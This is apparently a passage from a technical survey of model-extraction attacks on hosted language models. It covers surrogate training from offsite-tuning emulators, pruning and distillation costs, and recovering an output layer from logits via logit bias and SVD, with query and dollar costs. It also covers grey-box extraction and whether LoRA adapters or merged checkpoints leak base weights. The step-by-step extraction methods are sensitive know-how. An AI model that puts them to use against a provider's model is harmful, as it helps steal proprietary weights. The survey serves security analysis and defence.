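$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} p(t \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{\hat p(t \mid x_i)}$$

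This loss is zero when the two models agree completely. If the service returns only text, the client can train on the text.

The client trains new layers to replace the missing ones rather than solving for the missing weights. The new layers may learn to perform the same function with quite different weights, so the result is a surrogate, even if it contains some exact original layers.

### Defining the head start

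The emulator's head start is the amount of work it saves at equal final quality, compared with starting from the best openly available model. Let $q$ be the quality that the attacker is aiming for, such as a fidelity of 95 percent, and let $C(q)$ be the cost of reaching it from a given starting point. Then

$$H(q) = C_{\text{open}}(q) - C_{\text{emulator}}(q)$$

The work of copying the full model can be measured in queries or computation, and the head start can differ between the two. If an attacker needs 100 million queries when starting from an open model and 60 million when starting from the emulator, the emulator gives a head start of 40 million queries, or 40 percent. The head start is negative if the emulator is the worse starting point.

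Comparing the emulator with a randomly initialised network would be misleading, because no sensible attacker would start from one. Both attackers also need the same teacher, or the comparison would credit the emulator for the teacher's contribution. $H$ can change with $q$, so an emulator might be ahead at first and fall behind later, or the reverse.

### Strong strangers and weak relatives

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested how much an attacker's starting point matters. The victim models were versions of BERT-large, a public 24-layer language model, fine-tuned for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The attacker had none of the victim's training data. It took paragraphs from Wikipedia, made up nonsensical questions by drawing random words from each, and fine-tuned its own model on the victim's answers.

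The table below gives results on SQuAD, a reading test. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The victim model scored 90.6 out of 100.

| Attacker's starting point | Queries | Surrogate's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QANet, with pre-trained word vectors only | 87,599 | 58.9 |
| BERT-large | 87,599 | 86.1 |
| BERT-large | about 438,000 | 88.4 |
| BERT-large | about 876,000 | 89.4 |
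| XLNet-large | 87,599 | 89.2 |

XLNet-large is a different public model that outperforms BERT-large on many tasks. An attacker starting from XLNet-large used 87,599 queries, at an estimated cost of $115, to reach a score that took five to ten times as many queries when starting from BERT-large, even though the victim was built from BERT-large. Krishna and colleagues conclude that attackers do best with the most powerful model they can get, and that matching the victim's architecture matters less.

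Part of XLNet-large's lead is unrelated to theft, because it also learns SQuAD better from the real training data (92.8 against 90.6). The comparison with QANet is even less controlled, because QANet is far smaller and has a different design. QANet scored 79.5 when the attacker had the real SQuAD questions, so pre-training helped most when the queries were poor.

Starting from a model related to the victim did help in one comparison. An attacker who started from the 12-layer BERT-base scored 83.0 against a BERT-base victim but 81.2 against a BERT-large victim, although BERT-large is the stronger model.

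*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) gives a closer look at how copying depends on the relatedness of the thief's starting network to the victim's. Raj and Varma turned public image networks into classifiers by training a new last layer and leaving everything else unchanged. The thief could submit 5,000 unrelated photographs and received only the name of the winning class for each. In one set of attacks, the thief started from the victim's own public base. In another, it always started from ViT-L/16, the largest network in the study. The results below are fidelities in percent for Indoor-67 (room photographs in 67 classes) and Caltech-256 (objects in 256 classes).

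| Victim's base | Indoor-67, same base | Indoor-67, ViT-L/16 | Caltech-256, same base | Caltech-256, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.94 | 40.22 | 25.27 | 46.23 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.79 | 36.72 | 38.25 | 56.75 |
| ViT-S/16 | 58.73 | 49.70 | 61.23 | 54.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.49 | 46.79 | 61.14 | 54.72 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.51 | 60.52 | 60.95 | 62.94 |

In the last row, the victim and thief have the same base in both sets of attacks, so the two-point differences give an idea of the noise. In the ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 rows, a thief with the victim's own base did five to nine points better than one with a larger network. With the older ResNet networks, using the victim's base helped the thief little on Indoor-67 and lowered its score by about 20 points on Caltech-256.

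A thief can therefore do better with the victim's own weights than with a stronger model, provided that the shared weights are good. An emulator is less favourable to the thief because it is missing layers throughout the middle and may contain altered ones, whereas Raj and Varma's thieves shared every layer but the last with the victim.

### Public parts and private parts

Whether the shared weights were already public also matters. In *Gecko*, the private-inference system, the customer's machine runs a public image network and compresses the results with a fixed random projection, and the provider runs a small private classifier on them. One test on CIFAR-10 compared attackers who used a different public network, the same network as the customer, or the same network and projection. Their surrogate models did not become consistently more accurate as they shared more of the customer's components.

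In another test, on a set of 101 object classes, the attacker made 6,400 queries. The surrogate reached 85.71 percent accuracy when the attacker trained the whole public network, 83.38 percent when the attacker froze it, and 55.81 percent when the attacker also kept the provider's projection. Reusing the provider's components unchanged lowered accuracy because it left the attacker with less to adjust. A client with an emulator would probably also do better to train all of it, even though this would change the original layers it received.

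By contrast, exposing the provider's own trained weights raised attack accuracy by 43 to 44 points in the experiment described in the previous section. An emulator is closer to that case than to the reuse of a public network. But the paper does not report how many queries the exposed weights would save an attacker compared with the best public starting point.

### Pruned language models and the cost of retraining them

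Model developers regularly prune large language models, removing some of their parts, and then retrain what is left. A thief would attempt something similar with an emulator, so the developers' results show how much training the surviving weights can save.

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut LLaMA2-7B from seven billion weights to 2.7 billion and retrained it on 50 billion tokens. The smaller model averaged 56.7 percent on 11 tasks. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, averaged 55.7 percent. Xia and colleagues estimate that their method took 3 percent of the computation needed to train such a model from scratch.

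In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA combined pruning with distillation from the unpruned model to shrink a 15-billion-weight model to about eight billion weights. The result, Minitron 8B, scored 63.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, compared with 54.7 percent for NVIDIA's previous model of that size. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to other companies' open-weight models.

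More recent work uses the same approach on a larger scale. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) derives a family of reasoning models from one parent with 12 billion weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 14, 8 and 3 billion weights, all derived from the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small 3.1. The largest of the three scores 79.4 percent on MMLU, close to its parent's 81.0 percent.

| Study | Tokens after pruning | Training from scratch, for comparison | Share |
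|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 50 billion | 1 trillion (OpenLLaMA-3B-v2) | 5% |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion (Nemotron-3 8B) | 2.5% |
| Sreenivas and colleagues, 4-billion-weight models | 94 billion, plus about 100 billion to adjust the teacher | 15 trillion (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.3% |
| *Nemotron Elastic* | 110 billion | About 40 trillion | 0.3% |
| *Ministral 3* | 1 to 3 trillion | 15 trillion (Llama 3) or 36 trillion (Qwen 3) | 3–20% |

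The shares leave out the computation used to train the parent, which a thief wouldn't have to repeat. They are not strictly comparable, since some of the pruned models are weaker than the models in the comparison column. Even a small share can be a lot of work. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that the full procedure for one of Sreenivas and colleagues' models took between 2.3 and 7.5 days on about 256 data-centre processors, or roughly 14,000 to 46,000 processor-hours.

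### What the developers had that a client lacks

These developers had the complete parent model and used it at every stage. Muralidharan and colleagues ran 1,024 text samples through the model and ranked its neurons, attention heads and layers by importance to decide what to remove. But a client has to take whatever parts the provider sends, and the designers of recent schemes choose those parts partly to make the emulator perform badly.

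The developers could also use the parent as a teacher as often as they liked, with full access to its logits, but a client would have to send its text through the provider's service. At one dollar per million tokens, 94 billion tokens would cost $94,000, and the provider might well notice the traffic.

Having the parent model's training data also helped. Muralidharan and colleagues retrained on NVIDIA's own eight-trillion-token collection, which had been used to train the parent. This isn't essential, because Xia and colleagues managed with a public dataset. But Sreenivas and colleagues, who didn't have the original training data for the models they pruned, found that the parent was a worse teacher on unfamiliar text. They fixed this by first fine-tuning the parent on about 100 billion tokens of their own data. An offsite-tuning client can't do this because it has no access to the hidden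 layers.

A good part of the results is due to the teacher. Muralidharan and colleagues compared several ways of training a four-billion-weight model, using the same amount of computation for each. HellaSwag tests common sense. Random guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU.

| Starting point and training | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Pruned parent, ordinary training | 50.85 | 24.57 |
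| Pruned parent, distillation from the parent | 51.04 | 37.81 |

The inherited weights produced nearly all the improvement on HellaSwag, while the teacher produced nearly all of it on MMLU. A thief who starts from an open model can use the same teacher, so gains from the teacher would do little or nothing to make the emulator a better starting point.

### When inherited weights stop helping

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether more training can replace inherited weights. They trained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion. They also trained models of the same pruned shape from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The scores are average percentages over eight benchmarks.

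| What the pruning removed | Pruned, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Channels within layers (Minitron-width) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Channels within layers (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

With equal retraining, the pruned model always performed better than the randomly initialized one. But when the pruning had removed whole layers, the randomly initialized model did better if it was trained on 200 billion extra tokens. The pruned model's advantage also shrank as more was removed, and almost disappeared when only two of the 32 layers remained. The offsite-tuning packages in the previous section contained far more, between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the layers, so their weights should still save some training.

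The type of compression could also matter. Xiao and colleagues drop whole layers, which gave the weakest of these four starting points in Xu and colleagues' tests. GradOT sends most of the feed-forward neurons from every layer, which is closer to removing channels. It may therefore give a thief a better start than dropping layers would for the same number of weights, although it also compresses the attention matrices.

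Layer dropping seems to hurt reasoning more than factual knowledge. One of Sreenivas and colleagues' models, which kept 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, retained 90 percent of the parent's MMLU score after distillation. But *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same model retained only 49 percent of the parent's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 34 percent on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. Much longer retraining can avoid such losses. The eight-billion-weight Ministral 3 model solves 70.0 percent of the problems in a related programming test, compared with 71.6 percent for its parent, but its developers had trillions of tokens and the whole parent model.

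### The case for starting from a public model

All these savings are measured against training from scratch, which overstates the emulator's value, because an attacker could start from a public model instead. Public models have already been trained on trillions of tokens. They are also complete, so the attacker wouldn't have to repair missing layers before copying the full model.

In the closest comparison to the one needed here, Xia and colleagues continued training two models of about the same size, their pruned LLaMA2 and the public model INCITE-Base-3B. INCITE started with higher scores but soon levelled off, while the pruned model improved quickly and overtook it. They saw the same pattern in a preliminary test with much smaller Pythia models.

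These results favour the emulator, but the comparison has limits. INCITE had already been trained on 800 billion tokens from the same public dataset, so it may have had little left to learn from that data. Xia and colleagues also say that their training settings for INCITE may not have been the best. Neither model was trained with a teacher model. LLaMA2-7B, the pruned model's parent, was also much better than INCITE, averaging 64.6 percent against 54.7. Xia and colleagues say that a public model competitive with the parent may be a better starting point than the pruned model. If a provider's model is only slightly better than the public ones, its emulator could therefore be no better a starting point than a public model, or even a worse one.

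An attacker also doesn't need an emulator to learn from a model's outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe attackers who train their own model on a commercial model's answers, often by fine-tuning an existing one. They consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of parameters, but they don't consider it impractical to copy the model's behaviour. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) also treats query access as enough to approximate the teacher model. Withholding probabilities may not help much. When Krishna and colleagues' attacker received only the winning label, the copy's accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 91.4 to 91.3 percent.

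Zhao and colleagues also mention allegations that some AI developers have built powerful models this way, reportedly matching the leading commercial ones at a much lower cost, though some of the specific claims are contested. If these developers got most of their models' capability from outputs alone, an emulator could at best have sped up the work. It would not have supplied the research and training they did themselves, if those contributed more. Because the allegations concern developers that can train powerful models themselves, they are weak evidence of what a small client with a modest budget could do.

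An emulator could be more useful to an attacker who wants a copy that matches the provider's model even in its mistakes. An open model can learn to give good answers without making those mistakes. Original layers from the provider's model may carry the mistakes into the copy, as the client's own layers seemed to do in Li and colleagues' Train attack on image classifiers.

### The missing experiment

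No published study seems to have compared copying the same teacher from an emulator with copying it from an open model. Researchers could run this comparison by treating any model whose weights they hold as the hidden one. One attacker would start with the emulator and adapter, and another with the best public model. Both would get the same number of queries to the plug-in model, the same training text and the same computing time. Measuring accuracy and fidelity at several query and computing budgets would show how many queries and how much computation the emulator saves. A third attacker, starting with a model that has the emulator's architecture but random weights, would show how much of the benefit came from the disclosed weights.

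The usefulness of the test would depend largely on the choice of hidden model. Many offsite-tuning experiments use GPT2-XL and OPT, which are so old that an attacker could download something better. The hidden model should be stronger than every public model the attacker may use, and none of those models should descend from it. For example, if the hidden model were Mistral Small 3.1, the attacker could not be allowed to use the Ministral 3 models, which descend from it. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger public models would show how much stronger the hidden model has to be before its emulator gives an attacker any advantage.

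## What do hosted fine-tuning services reveal about the weights?

A client of a hosted fine-tuning service can query the tuned model and see a few training metrics, but does not get the provider's layers, activations or gradients. Researchers have recovered the whole last layer of two commercial language models from the models' answers alone. That layer is a small part of a large model, and the main providers have since blocked the method. No published attack appears to have recovered inner layers through a hosted service.

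### What the client sends and gets back

The fields that OpenAI's documentation lists for a fine-tuning job don't include weights. According to OpenAI's programming reference, a client can choose settings such as the number of examples in each training step, the number of passes through the data and the size of the steps. The same reference describes the job record that the client gets back, which contains these settings, a random seed and a file of results. Each checkpoint also comes with loss and accuracy figures for the training data and any validation data, according to a copy of the documentation on Tessl, a site for software developers.

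*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar interface for Google's Gemini models. The interface took pairs of input and output texts and returned the training loss after every step. Google's cloud service also let clients choose the size of the adapter, according to *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). But neither Google's nor OpenAI's documentation explained the fine-tuning method in detail, and OpenAI's didn't specify whether it used low-rank updates. Clients therefore couldn't tell from the documentation which weights their training jobs had changed.

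OpenAI's fine-tuning service now covers mostly old models. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has refused new jobs from customers who haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as base models on January 14, 2027. As of April 2026, the GPT-5 models were not on the public list of models that clients could fine-tune, according to *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The risk to OpenAI's newer models therefore comes mainly from ordinary queries.

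### How answers reveal the last layer

The last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication. The transformer blocks turn a prompt $p$ into a final activation $g(p)$ with $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the width of the model. The output projection matrix $W$ then turns this activation into $l$ logits, one for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA-7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its logits for a prompt depend on only 4,096 numbers. An attacker can discover the width by comparing the logits for many prompts.

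Take a toy model with a width of 2 and four tokens:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three prompts produce the final activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the logits, which are (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (2, −1, 1, 5). The third set of logits is the second minus the first. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two sets, because any pair of activations is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker concludes from this pattern that the width is 2.

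For a real model, the attacker writes the logits for $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. With the unseen final activations as the columns of $H$,

$$Q = W H$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed $h$, however many prompts the attacker sends. With more than $h$ sufficiently varied prompts, the rank normally equals $h$.

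Rounding errors make the count harder because every new column looks slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which ScaleOT also uses to compress attention weights. It writes $Q$ as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure the strengths of the patterns in $Q$. The first $h$ singular values are large, and the rest are close to zero because they come only from rounding. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the number of large values stopped growing once the attacker had sent more than 2,048 prompts.

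On five of six open models, this method gave the true width or missed it by one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

### From the width to the weights

The same decomposition yields the layer itself, apart from one unknown matrix. Keeping only the $h$ largest singular values,

$$U \Sigma = W G$$

where $G$ is some invertible $h$-by-$h$ matrix. In the toy model, the attacker can see why without any decomposition, by writing the first two answers side by side:

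$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows the matrix on the left, which is the secret layer multiplied by the two final activations, which the attacker doesn't know. Singular value decomposition does the same with thousands of answers at once, which reduces the effect of rounding.

More logits would not reveal $G$, because $WG$ and $G^{-1}g(p)$ give the same logits as $W$ and $g(p)$. A client can't separate two linear layers in a row for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues show that the attacker could in theory narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, which would halve the number of unknowns, but they have no efficient way to do so. They also suggest that a provider might reveal $G$ by storing its weights in 4 or 8 bits, because only the right $G$ would put every recovered weight on one of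 the few permitted values. Finding that $G$ is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

To measure their accuracy on the open models, Carlini and colleagues chose the $G$ that best aligned the recovered layer with the real one. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. Four of the six models ran in FP16, so the limited precision that spoils attacks on inner blocks does little harm to this attack, which needs no tiny steps or second derivatives.

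The layer is a modest prize. With a width of 4,096 and 32,000 tokens, it has

$$4{,}096 \times 32{,}000 \approx 131 \text{ million}$$

weights, less than 2 percent of a model with seven billion. The unknown $G$ has another 16.8 million entries, so the attacker still lacks about an eighth of the numbers that specify the layer. In larger models the share is smaller. The last layer of LLaMA-65B, with a width of 8,192 and the same vocabulary, contains about 0.4 percent of the weights.

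### Logits from a service that doesn't return them

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which developers use to steer what a model writes. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct all the logits.

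A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that depends on all the logits. Within one answer the constant is the same for every token, so it drops out when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another. The attacker chooses a likely token $R$ as a reference and adds a large bias $B$ to another token $i$, which lifts it into the top five. With $y$ for the reported log-probabilities,

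$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose the logits are 5 for $R$ and −2 for $i$. A bias of 10 raises the logit for $i$ to 8. The log-probability of $i$ is then 3 higher than that of $R$, and subtracting the bias gives −7, the true difference between the logits. Differences are enough because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Each query reveals four logits this way. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the attacker needs 8,000 queries per prompt. A width of 4,096 requires more than 4,096 prompts, so the total is about 33 million queries.

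Stricter limits make the attack more expensive but don't stop it. Suppose the service reports only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. If the attacker applies that bias to another token, the top token becomes slightly more likely, and the attacker can calculate the other token's probability from the size of the change. For instance, applying the bias to a token with a probability of 10 percent raises the top token's probability from 50 to about 53.4 percent. Even if the service reports no probabilities, the attacker can increase a token's bias until the model chooses it, and use the bias required to measure how far it was behind the top token.

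| The service reports | Bias allowed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | Any size | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Only the chosen token | Any size | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The figures come from Carlini and colleagues, and the last row shows the best of three methods. The bias matters more than the log-probabilities because all three attacks depend on it.

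### Five OpenAI models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models available on January 1, 2024. They measured the width of all five and extracted the full layer from two. For the other three, they only estimated the cost of extracting the layer, to keep the weights secure.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
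| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. It also let them compare the extracted layers with the real ones. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. The researchers then deleted the data.

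This is still the best evidence that outsiders can obtain exact weights from a commercial language model, but the attack doesn't give them a working model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the layer, apart from what its width suggests about the model's size. The attack didn't depend on rare expertise, since *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reported the same weakness at about the same time.

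### The route today

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A provider can remove the bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse queries that ask for a bias and log-probabilities together. The last option leaves both features available but makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had restricted their APIs further, returning only the log-probability of the token the model produced and no longer letting users bias the logits. The 2024 attack doesn't work under these restrictions, but the weakness comes from the shape of the last layer, so a service that brought back the old features would be vulnerable again.

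Ellis and colleagues also tested how much an attacker can still learn, using a method called NightVision. It sends the model strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and rare scripts, to which the model might reply with almost any token. It samples many replies to each prompt and keeps the tokens that appear in replies to every prompt. The log-probabilities of these tokens form a smaller version of the matrix $Q$, whose singular values indicate the model's width. Response times then help estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights.

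On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of the width were off by 23 percent on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53 percent. The attack doesn't recover any weights, and without the exact width, an attacker can't get a clean view of the layer either.

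NightVision is also much more expensive. Recovering the exact width of ada cost one dollar in 2024. For models with billions of weights, NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million.

### A private last layer on a public model

The unknown matrix $G$ disappears if the attacker knows the final activations. In the toy model, an attacker who knew that the first two answers came from (1, 2) and (3, 1) could solve for $W$ exactly, as for any linear layer with known inputs and outputs. In practice, an attacker can know the activations when a company adds a private last layer to an unchanged public model.

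Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, attacked text classifiers of this kind. The public part was either BERT, which turns a text into an activation of 768 numbers, or a smaller version that produces 512. The private layer turned the activation into a score for each class. The attacker ran texts through its own copy of BERT to get the activations, sent the same texts to the service, and collected the log-probabilities it returned.

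With two classes, the difference between the two log-probabilities is a linear function of the activation $v$:

$$\log p_2 - \log p_1 = (a_2 - a_1)^{\top} v + (b_2 - b_1)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the private weights for the two classes, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are added constants. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, and the service's answers for the two classes differ by 5 at (1, 0), by 2 at (0, 1) and by 6 at (1, 1). The difference between the constants is then 5 + 2 − 6 = 1, and the difference between the weights is (4, 1). The attacker learns only these differences, but they are enough to reproduce every prediction.

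BERT's activation has 768 numbers, so with the constant there are 769 unknowns, and each query supplies one equation. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues needed exactly 769 queries to copy a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative (SST-2). The copy agreed with the original on every test input. Their copy also matched the original on every test input for MNLI, a three-class task about whether one sentence follows from another, using about twice as many queries as the activation has numbers. The attacker doesn't have to choose special inputs, so the queries can look like a customer's.

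Companies often fine-tune the public part too, so the attacker's activations are only approximately right. The table shows the original classifier's accuracy and the copy's agreement with it, both in percent.

| Task and public model | Public part frozen: accuracy / agreement | Public part fine-tuned: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 75 / 100 | 91 / 83 |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 70 / 100 | 87 / 79 |
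| MNLI, BERT-base | 43 / 100 | 83 / 44 |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45 / 100 | 77 / 44 |

The attack works perfectly on the weakest classifiers, but a model that scores 43 percent on a task where guessing scores 33 is hardly worth stealing. Fine-tuning nearly doubles that model's accuracy and makes the attack ineffective. On SST-2, a copy of the fine-tuned BERT-base classifier made with 1,821 queries still agrees with the original on 83 percent of inputs. Training a surrogate with the method of Krishna and colleagues raises agreement by about ten points but takes 67,349 queries.

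Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The attacker first trains a copy of the whole classifier on the service's answers, then discards the copy's last layer and solves for a new one. With 39,270 queries on MNLI, this raised agreement with a DistilBERT classifier from 65.4 to 69.4 percent. Most of the other gains were smaller, and with only one or two thousand queries the trained copy usually did better without the new layer. Once the public part has changed, the attacker gets only a surrogate, not the exact weights.

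A client of a hosted service normally can't use this attack against the provider's base model, because it has no copy of the layers that produce the activations. The attack becomes relevant if the provider built its model from a public one and changed little except the last layer, but then little of the model was secret to begin with.

### Copying the rest by distillation

An attacker who has the last layer but can't solve for the others can train replacements for them. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tried this on DistilGPT-2, an open model with six layers and about 81 million weights. They first recovered the last layer, a projection matrix, by singular value decomposition, using fewer than 10,000 queries. They then froze it inside new models with four to eight layers (67 to 95 million weights) and trained the new blocks to match the target's logits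 on Wikipedia text. The attack took less than 24 hours of processor time.

Gharami and colleagues report that their six-layer copy had a perplexity only 7.3 percent higher than the target's, and that its internal activations were 97.6 percent similar. They conclude that an attacker with a small budget can copy a production-grade model, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

The perplexities that Gharami and colleagues report on WikiText-2, 1,826 for the target and 1,959 for the copy, look wrong. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports 49.33 for DistilGPT-2 on the same dataset. Differences in text preparation can change perplexity, but hardly by a factor of 37. The target in Gharami and colleagues' test predicted so badly that a copy could come close to its score without having learned much.

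Their measure of the disagreement between the two models' predictions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, supports the same conclusion. It is zero when the predictions are identical, and the six-layer copy scored 15.66. A model that gave every token in DistilGPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability would score at most 10.8. Unless the paper scaled its figures in some way, the copy matched the target's predictions less well than that model would have.

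The choice of target also exaggerates what the last layer contributes. Each layer in the copies adds 7.1 million weights, so DistilGPT-2's six layers have about 43 million. The other 38 million or so are nearly all in the matrix that the model uses for both its input and its output. Recovering this matrix gives the attacker almost half the model, compared with less than 2 percent of a seven-billion-weight model. Gharami and colleagues don't report a copy trained without the recovered layer, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the layer helped.

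Finally, the attack assumes that the service returns more unrounded logits per query than the model's width, or at least 769 for DistilGPT-2. Gharami and colleagues cite the 2024 work to argue that attackers can obtain logits from commercial services, but the providers have since removed the features that made this possible. Ordinary distillation works from text and doesn't need the last layer, so it remains the more realistic way to copy a hosted model.

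### What fine-tuning adds to ordinary queries

A fine-tuning client gets training figures that an ordinary user doesn't. Labunets and colleagues showed that the training losses a service reports can carry information about a frozen model. In response, Google restricted the settings of its fine-tuning service in April 2025.

A reported loss may carry some information about the weights, but far too little to reveal them. It is a single number, often an average over many tokens. Even if each loss contained 32 bits of new information, a client would need 3.5 billion losses to specify seven billion 16-bit weights, and it would still have to solve the resulting equations. By comparison, the client in the U-shaped split of LLaMA2-chat-7B described earlier receives 8,192 numbers for every token.

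The client can also query the same model before and after tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compare the last layers of the two versions to learn how a provider fine-tunes. If tuning changes only the inner layers, both versions have the same $W$, and their combined logits form a matrix of rank at most $h$. If tuning adds an update of rank $r$ to the last layer, the combined rank can rise to $h + r$. A client with complete logits could tell whether the provider had changed the last layer, and perhaps the rank of the update. But this would reveal more about the tuning method than about the base model, and current services don't return complete logits.

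A tuned model is a better teacher for a surrogate on the client's task, but not obviously on other tasks, since what the tuning added came from the client's own examples. No published study appears to have compared the resources needed to copy a model with and without fine-tuning access.

Services differ in how much they return, so these limits don't apply equally to all of them. If a more flexible service such as Tinker returned complete logits for a secret model, that model's last layer would be as exposed as those of ada and babbage. A service that lets clients download their adapters gives them the adapter weights, but not the base model's weights.

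### Why the inner layers have stayed hidden

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, because everything before it is non-linear. Two years later, no one seems to have published a way to do so through a hosted service. The 2026 recoveries of inner blocks, including Shi and Fu's, all relied on access that a hosted service doesn't give, such as the block's own inputs and outputs.

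An attacker who has recovered the last layer as $WG$ can solve for $G^{-1}g(p)$ from the complete logits for any prompt. This is the normalised output of the last transformer block, multiplied by an unknown matrix $G^{-1}$ that is the same for every prompt. The attacker would then see nearly what a client sees at the output of a U-shaped split.

An attacker still couldn't feed arbitrary numerical inputs to the model, since a hosted service accepts only text. Carlini and colleagues list this among the reasons older attacks on ReLU networks don't work on commercial language models. They also cite smooth activation functions, attention and normalisation steps, model size and the limited precision of outputs. Researchers have since overcome some of these obstacles, but only in isolated blocks.

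## Do LoRA adapters and merged checkpoints reveal the base model?

A LoRA adapter doesn't contain the weights of its base model, and no one appears to have rebuilt a frozen base from adapters or from the gradients that train them. Merged checkpoints, which combine the base weights with the adapter's update, reveal far more. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) reconstructs the original weights of three well-known models almost exactly, using 5 to 12 merged checkpoints for each.

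### What an adapter contains

A matrix with a LoRA adapter turns an input $x$ into

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank $r$ is 16, $W_0$ contains 16.8 million numbers and the adapter contains 131,072, which is too few to store the base matrix.

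Ordinary fine-tuning would change $W_0$ using the full weight gradient, $G = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial W_0$. LoRA training uses only two projections of it, which He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, write as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r} B^{\top} G, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, G A^{\top}$$

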